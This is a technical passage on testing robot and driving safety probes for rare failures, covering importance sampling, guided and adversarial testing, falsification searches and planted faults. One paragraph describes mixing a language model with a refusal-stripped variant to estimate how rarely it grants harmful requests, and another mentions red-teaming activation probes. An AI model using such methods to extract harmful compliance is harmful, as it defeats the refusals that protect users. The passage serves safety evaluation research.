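Suppose a tester collects 200 states of each of four kinds, and the probe has the error rates shown here:

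| | Clearly safe | Barely safe | Barely unsafe | Clearly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the probe | 1% | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| States in the test set | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors in the test set | 2 | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| States per 10,000 in deployment | 9,500 | 400 | 20 | 80 |
| Errors per 10,000 in deployment | 95 | 80 | 6 | 4 |

The probe misclassifies 112 of the 800 test states (14%), but only 1.85% of states in deployment. Its false-safe rate falls from 17.5% in the test to 10% in deployment because barely unsafe states make up half of the unsafe states in the test but only a fifth of those in deployment. However, its alarms are less reliable in deployment, where only 34% are correct, compared with 89% in the test.

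Weighting each error rate by how common that kind of state is in deployment, a form of the importance sampling mentioned earlier, recovers the deployment error:

0.95 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% + 0.002 × 30% + 0.008 × 5% = 1.85%.

Adjusting only for the overall share of unsafe states would give 10.6%, because half of the safe test states are close to the boundary, compared with 4% of the safe states in deployment.

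The enriched set is still useful, since a random sample would need about 100,000 states to include 200 barely unsafe ones. But the tester needs a separate random sample from deployment to estimate the weights, and a new one whenever the policy changes.

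## Searching for failures on purpose in simulation

Random testing requires many trials when failures are rare. If a robot fails once in a million trials, 100 million trials produce about 100 failures, and that count typically varies by about 10 from one batch to the next. Estimating the rate to within 10% therefore takes about 100 million independent trials. Researchers can reduce this number by making dangerous situations more common in a simulator and then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for the change. They can also use a simulator to search for states in which a safety probe is wrong, although they have mostly tried such searches on driving and walking policies.

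### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws situations from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more frequent. If p(x) is the ordinary probability of situation x and q(x) is its probability under the proposal, the estimated failure rate after n trials is

P̂ = (1/n) Σ W(x_i) · C_i, with W(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where C_i is 1 if trial i fails and 0 otherwise. Each failure counts for less if the proposal made it more common.

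Suppose the proposal makes the one-in-a-million failure happen in 10% of trials, and every failing trial has a weight of 0.00001. The estimate is correct on average, because 0.1 × 0.00001 is one in a million. Its relative error after n trials is √(0.9/(0.1n)), or √(9/n), which falls to 10% at n = 900.

A poor proposal makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose the robot can fail by falling or by colliding, and each happens once in two million ordinary trials. The proposal produces falls in 10% of trials but collisions in only 1 in 100,000, so a fall has a weight of 0.000005 and a collision 0.05. A batch of 900 trials has a 99% chance of containing no collision. The estimate is then about half the true rate, yet its calculated error is only 10%. In the remaining 1% of batches, a single collision pushes the estimate to about 56 times the true rate. The average over many batches is correct, but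 the estimate from nearly every batch is too low. If the proposal never produces collisions, the average is also too low.

### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

A good proposal requires some idea of where the failures are. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) is an early demonstration of how to get that idea. It tested a simulated car that had to avoid the walls of a race track and a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. The tester could choose only the starting conditions, which were the shape of the track for the car and the initial pose for the humanoid.

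Uesato and colleagues wanted a failure predictor f(x), a network that estimates the chance of failure from start x. The final humanoid fell only once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough falls to train the predictor would have taken far more episodes than the roughly 300,000 used to train the humanoid. Earlier versions of the humanoid had fallen much more often, so the researchers trained the predictor on the existing training records, which included those falls.

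To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the final agent on the track or pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They also used the predictor to build a proposal distribution for estimating the failure rate.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided testing | 5 | 33 |
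| Reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The figures for estimating the failure rate are the numbers of episodes that gave a 95% chance of an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate. Guided testing reduces the number of episodes much less for estimating the rate, because that requires sampling every dangerous region, while finding a failure requires sampling only one. Including the time to train the predictor, guided testing found failures 27 times faster in clock time for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

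The proposal q(x) that estimates the failure rate with the least variance is proportional to p(x)√f(x), where p(x) is the ordinary probability of start x and f(x) is its risk of failure. The variance depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all starts, which this choice minimizes. To sample from it, the tester draws an ordinary start and keeps it with probability √f(x). A start with a 1% risk is kept 10% of the time and one with a 0.01% risk 1% of the time, so 100 times the risk makes a start only ten times as likely to be kept. Concentrating harder on the riskiest starts would leave only a few heavily weighted trials for the mildly risky ones, which may be far more numerous.

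Guided testing also helped to choose between agents. Among 50 versions of the humanoid, random testing found no failures in 36, so it couldn't rank them. Using the guided estimates to choose gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have picked on average. The latest version was not always the most reliable.

The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the predictor underestimates the risk in some region, the proposal rarely samples it, and the estimate will often be too low, as in the collision example. Uesato and colleagues reply that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk. They also suggest running random testing alongside, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. All starts came from the environment's ordinary distribution, so the search could not reveal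 failures outside it, which is a limitation under policy shift.

### Traffic that provokes collisions

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, extended the approach from starting conditions to whole drives. Their test controls the surrounding cars and occasionally makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The weight of a drive is then a product over its time steps,

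W = Π p(u_k | s_k) / q(u_k | s_k)

where s_k is the traffic situation at step k and u_k is what the other cars do.

Such products can become very small or very large. If each of 100 steps had a ratio of 0.9 or 1.1, the weight could be anywhere from 0.00003 to about 14,000. Feng and colleagues therefore changed the other cars' behavior only at critical moments, when a crash was possible within about a second, and left every other ratio at 1. They trained the adversarial traffic on those moments alone and discarded the other 99.8% of the time steps in their basic highway test.

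In that test, estimating the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, would have taken 190 million drives of 400 meters in ordinary simulated traffic. With the adversarial traffic it took 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in 0.32% of these drives, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. If all crashes had carried the same weight, about 9,300 drives would have been enough, so the unequal weights made the test about ten times longer.

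One version of the adversarial traffic was a poor proposal. It caused more crashes as it trained, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate came out too low, so producing many failures does not prove that a test covers them all.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied a related method to a newer version of the same open-source driving software, Autoware. They simulated about 3,500 laps of a test track and estimated 0.003 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had listed in advance. In one, which the developers then fixed, the software replanned its path and then got stuck when another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position.

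A car this unsafe would crash about every 330 miles in ordinary simulated traffic too, so the saving matters more for safer cars. The test also gave the software the true positions of other road users instead of camera images, which bypassed the stage at which an encoder can lose information. The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the traffic model that supplies p. Liu and colleagues tuned theirs until simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones (2.93 against 3.00 crashes per million miles). Even with that match, if real drivers ran red lights ten times as often as the model assumes, the resulting crashes would get only about a tenth of the weight they should.

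### Letting a less careful policy act

Another way to make rare states common is to generate them with a less careful policy. Language-model researchers tried this in 2026 with a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, and a variant that no longer refused harmful requests. They mixed the two models' scores for each next token, giving the original a weight of α and the variant a weight of 1 − α. They then measured how often the mixture complied with a request, using values of α at which it complied fairly often. The logarithm of that rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, so they extended the line to α = 1 to estimate the rate for the original model.

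For example, if a mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5, 1% at 0.65 and 0.1% at 0.8, the rate falls tenfold for every 0.15 increase in α. Extending that trend to the original model, at α = 1, gives a compliance rate of about 1 in 21,000, although nobody has seen that model comply.

The researchers tested the method on requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to identify which of these the model would grant at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better than importance sampling with the unsafe variant as the proposal. This shows that the method ranks requests well, which is a weaker result than predicting each rate accurately. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and it could fail if the variant usually complies in one way and the original,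 on rare occasions, complies in another.

The equivalent for a robot would be to run a mixture of a careful controller and a reckless one in a simulator. The simulator can label every unsafe state the mixture reaches, so a safety probe can be tested on those states without extrapolation. Extrapolation or reweighting is needed only to estimate how often the careful controller would reach the states that the probe misses.

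### Searching for states that the probe misses

A more direct approach is to search for states that the simulator labels unsafe and the probe calls safe. The search chooses a starting state s_0 and a sequence of actions. The simulator computes each later state s_t and its camera image, the encoder produces the latent state z_t, and the probe outputs l(z_t), which is positive for "safe". Let h(s) be the true safety of a state according to the simulator, with negative values for unsafe states. The search can then maximize

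J = max over t of min { −h(s_t), l(z_t) }.

J is positive only if the robot passes through an unsafe state that the probe calls safe. With a mug that can tip over, three states might score as follows:

| State of the mug | True safety h | Probe output l | min { −h, l } |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing firmly | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Tipping, and the probe detects it | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Starting to tip, and the probe misses it | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

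The two quantities need comparable scales, or one of them will dominate the search. The optimizer uses the graded score to identify which candidates are closer to a miss. Uesato and colleagues point out that common search methods work badly when the only signal is a rare yes-or-no failure.

Searching for starting conditions and inputs that make a system violate a safety requirement is usually called *falsification*. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refines its best candidates. The planner in the wall task used the same method, so a planner may find by accident the kind of failure that a tester searches for deliberately.

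Near misses are a promising place to start. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a tool that finds near misses in simulated drives that had no failures, then slightly alters the situation around each one. Many of these changes caused a failure.

The search must also start from a state that could occur, use only actions within the robot's limits, and derive each state from the last by the simulator's physics. Every state it finds is then reachable, at least in the simulator. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also excludes scenarios in which a collision is unavoidable, since no driver could pass them. The same exclusion makes sense when testing a safety filter, but not when testing a probe, which should recognize a falling mug even if nothing could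 have saved it.

A reachable state may still be very implausible. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates dangerous traffic but penalizes departures from a learned model of normal traffic, and it filters out implausible opponents such as parked cars that block nobody. Such a penalty can cause problems for a probe that has to cope with policy shift. If "normal" means what the old policy did, the penalty steers the search away from states that a new policy might reach.

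### Why the search should not run over latent vectors

Searching directly over latent vectors would take much less computation, because the probe is a small network and the search would need no simulator. But most vectors match no real state. For example, if an encoder represents a joint's angle θ by the pair (cos θ, sin θ), every angle lies on a circle of radius 1, and the vector (3, 0) corresponds to no angle. The probe still produces an output for that vector, but there is no correct label to compare it with. A search over starting conditions and actions avoids this problem because each latent state comes with a simulated situation.

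A safety filter evaluates the world model's predictions, so it uses latent states that were not encoded from camera images. A tester can check the filter on these states by running the same start and actions through both the simulator and the world model, then comparing the probe's output for each predicted latent state with the simulator's label for that step. If the probe is right about the simulator's encoded image for the same step but wrong about the predicted state, the fault lies in the transition model or in how the probe handles predicted states. If it is wrong about the image too, there is an error in the sensors, the encoder or the probe.

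A search that runs only inside the world model can't find unsafe states that the probe labels safe, because the probe is the only source of safety labels for predicted steps. Kim and colleagues trained their filter on the world model's predictions because they had no simulator for the wax task. That is a reasonable way to train a filter, but searching those predictions would not reveal which unsafe states the probe misses.

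### Retraining and searching again

The tester can add the misses to the training data with their correct labels, retrain the probe and search again. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes such a loop for control policies. Guo and colleagues used one to train driving policies. In each round, a generator produced dangerous traffic for the current policy, the policy drove through it in simulation, and they trained the policy further on the results. The generator found 9% more collisions than the best earlier method on one driving dataset and up to 21% more on another. The retrained policies also became more robust.

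After retraining, the tester has to run a new search instead of replaying the old misses, which the probe may have memorized. Uesato and colleagues tried replaying failures with their humanoids as a simple alternative to the failure predictor. They restarted each final agent from every pose that had made it fall during training. One of the five agents survived all of them, but random testing showed that it still fell from other poses. A new search should therefore use new starting conditions, and preferably a different search method, since a single method may keep missing the same region.

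Retraining also can't fix every miss. If the encoder merges a hazard with a safe case, as in the maze that Mootz and colleagues built, adding the hazard to the training data turns a miss into a false alarm or has no effect. The tester should measure false alarms on ordinary data after every round. If false alarms keep rising while new searches find the same kind of miss, the encoder probably needs to change.

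Researchers have tested parts of this procedure on probes. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) rebuilt the high-stakes probe described earlier and ran an automated search against it. The search found many false positives and false negatives despite the probe's high AUROC, but the study did not retrain the probe on them. The experiments by Uesato, Feng, Guo and their colleagues all looked for failures of a policy, not a probe. Applying the full loop to a probe on a robot's world model is therefore an inference from these results, but a fairly safe one, because the search needs only a simulator that can label states.

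Using weaker versions of the probe to guide the search is more speculative. Early versions, or versions trained on a fraction of the data, presumably miss more unsafe states, and a predictor trained on their misses could help find where the final probe will fail. This should work well when the failures come from an encoder that all the versions share, but it may work badly when the final probe has learned a misleading pattern that the early versions had not yet learned.

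Even a successful search doesn't give the probe's false-safe rate. An optimizer moves toward the highest-scoring states, so the probability q that it visits a given state is unknown and the importance weights can't be calculated. Estimating the rate requires sampling from a proposal distribution with known probabilities, as in the driving tests.

### When a search finds nothing

*Counterexample-Guided Repair* describes such searches as sound but not complete, meaning that every failure they return is real but they can miss others. *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (2019) uses a search that stops after about a million trials without a failure, and then reports that the policy "likely" meets its requirement. The 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 3 in a million if those trials were independent and random, but an optimizer's trials are not,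 and they may all have tested the same small region where the policy doesn't fail.

A search that finds no failures is informative only if it would probably have found one that existed. A search's power is its probability of finding a failure that exists. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a probe has a serious blind spot. If a search with 90% power finds nothing, that chance falls to 9%, but if the search has only 20% power, it falls to 44%.

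Testers can measure a search's power by planting faults and counting how many it finds. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, planted faults in a simulated car's software, such as halving the distance at which it could see road markings. They compared random road maps with maps chosen to cover as many of 216 situation types as possible. With equal computing time, the chosen maps covered about 80% of the types and the random ones 36%, but the chosen maps were only very slightly better at revealing the faults.

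Hawkins and Alexander planted 20 faults but used only the seven that were relatively easy to trigger, because the car had many failures of its own that would have obscured the rest. Power measured on easy faults probably overstates the power to detect subtle ones. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) accounts for the car's own failures by running the same 100 situations with and without the planted faults and counting only the extra crashes.

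A tester could plant a blind spot in a safety probe by retraining it without one kind of unsafe state, such as mugs tipping to the left. The tester would have to confirm that the retrained probe misses these states, since it may have learned to recognize them from mugs tipping to the right. Someone who doesn't know what was removed would then run the search. If the search finds 18 of 20 such blind spots, its estimated power is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. The blind spots should vary in size and kind, because a search may find every large one but almost no small ones.

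The frozen filter in the maze would be a useful extra check on the search, since its blind spot arose naturally and its designers know exactly what it misses. If a search could not find block hazards there, we should have little trust in it elsewhere.

Planted blind spots measure the search's power to detect failures only for dangers that the simulator can produce. If the simulated road is always dry, the search cannot find the states in which ice would make the probe or the filter fail, even if it finds every planted fault.
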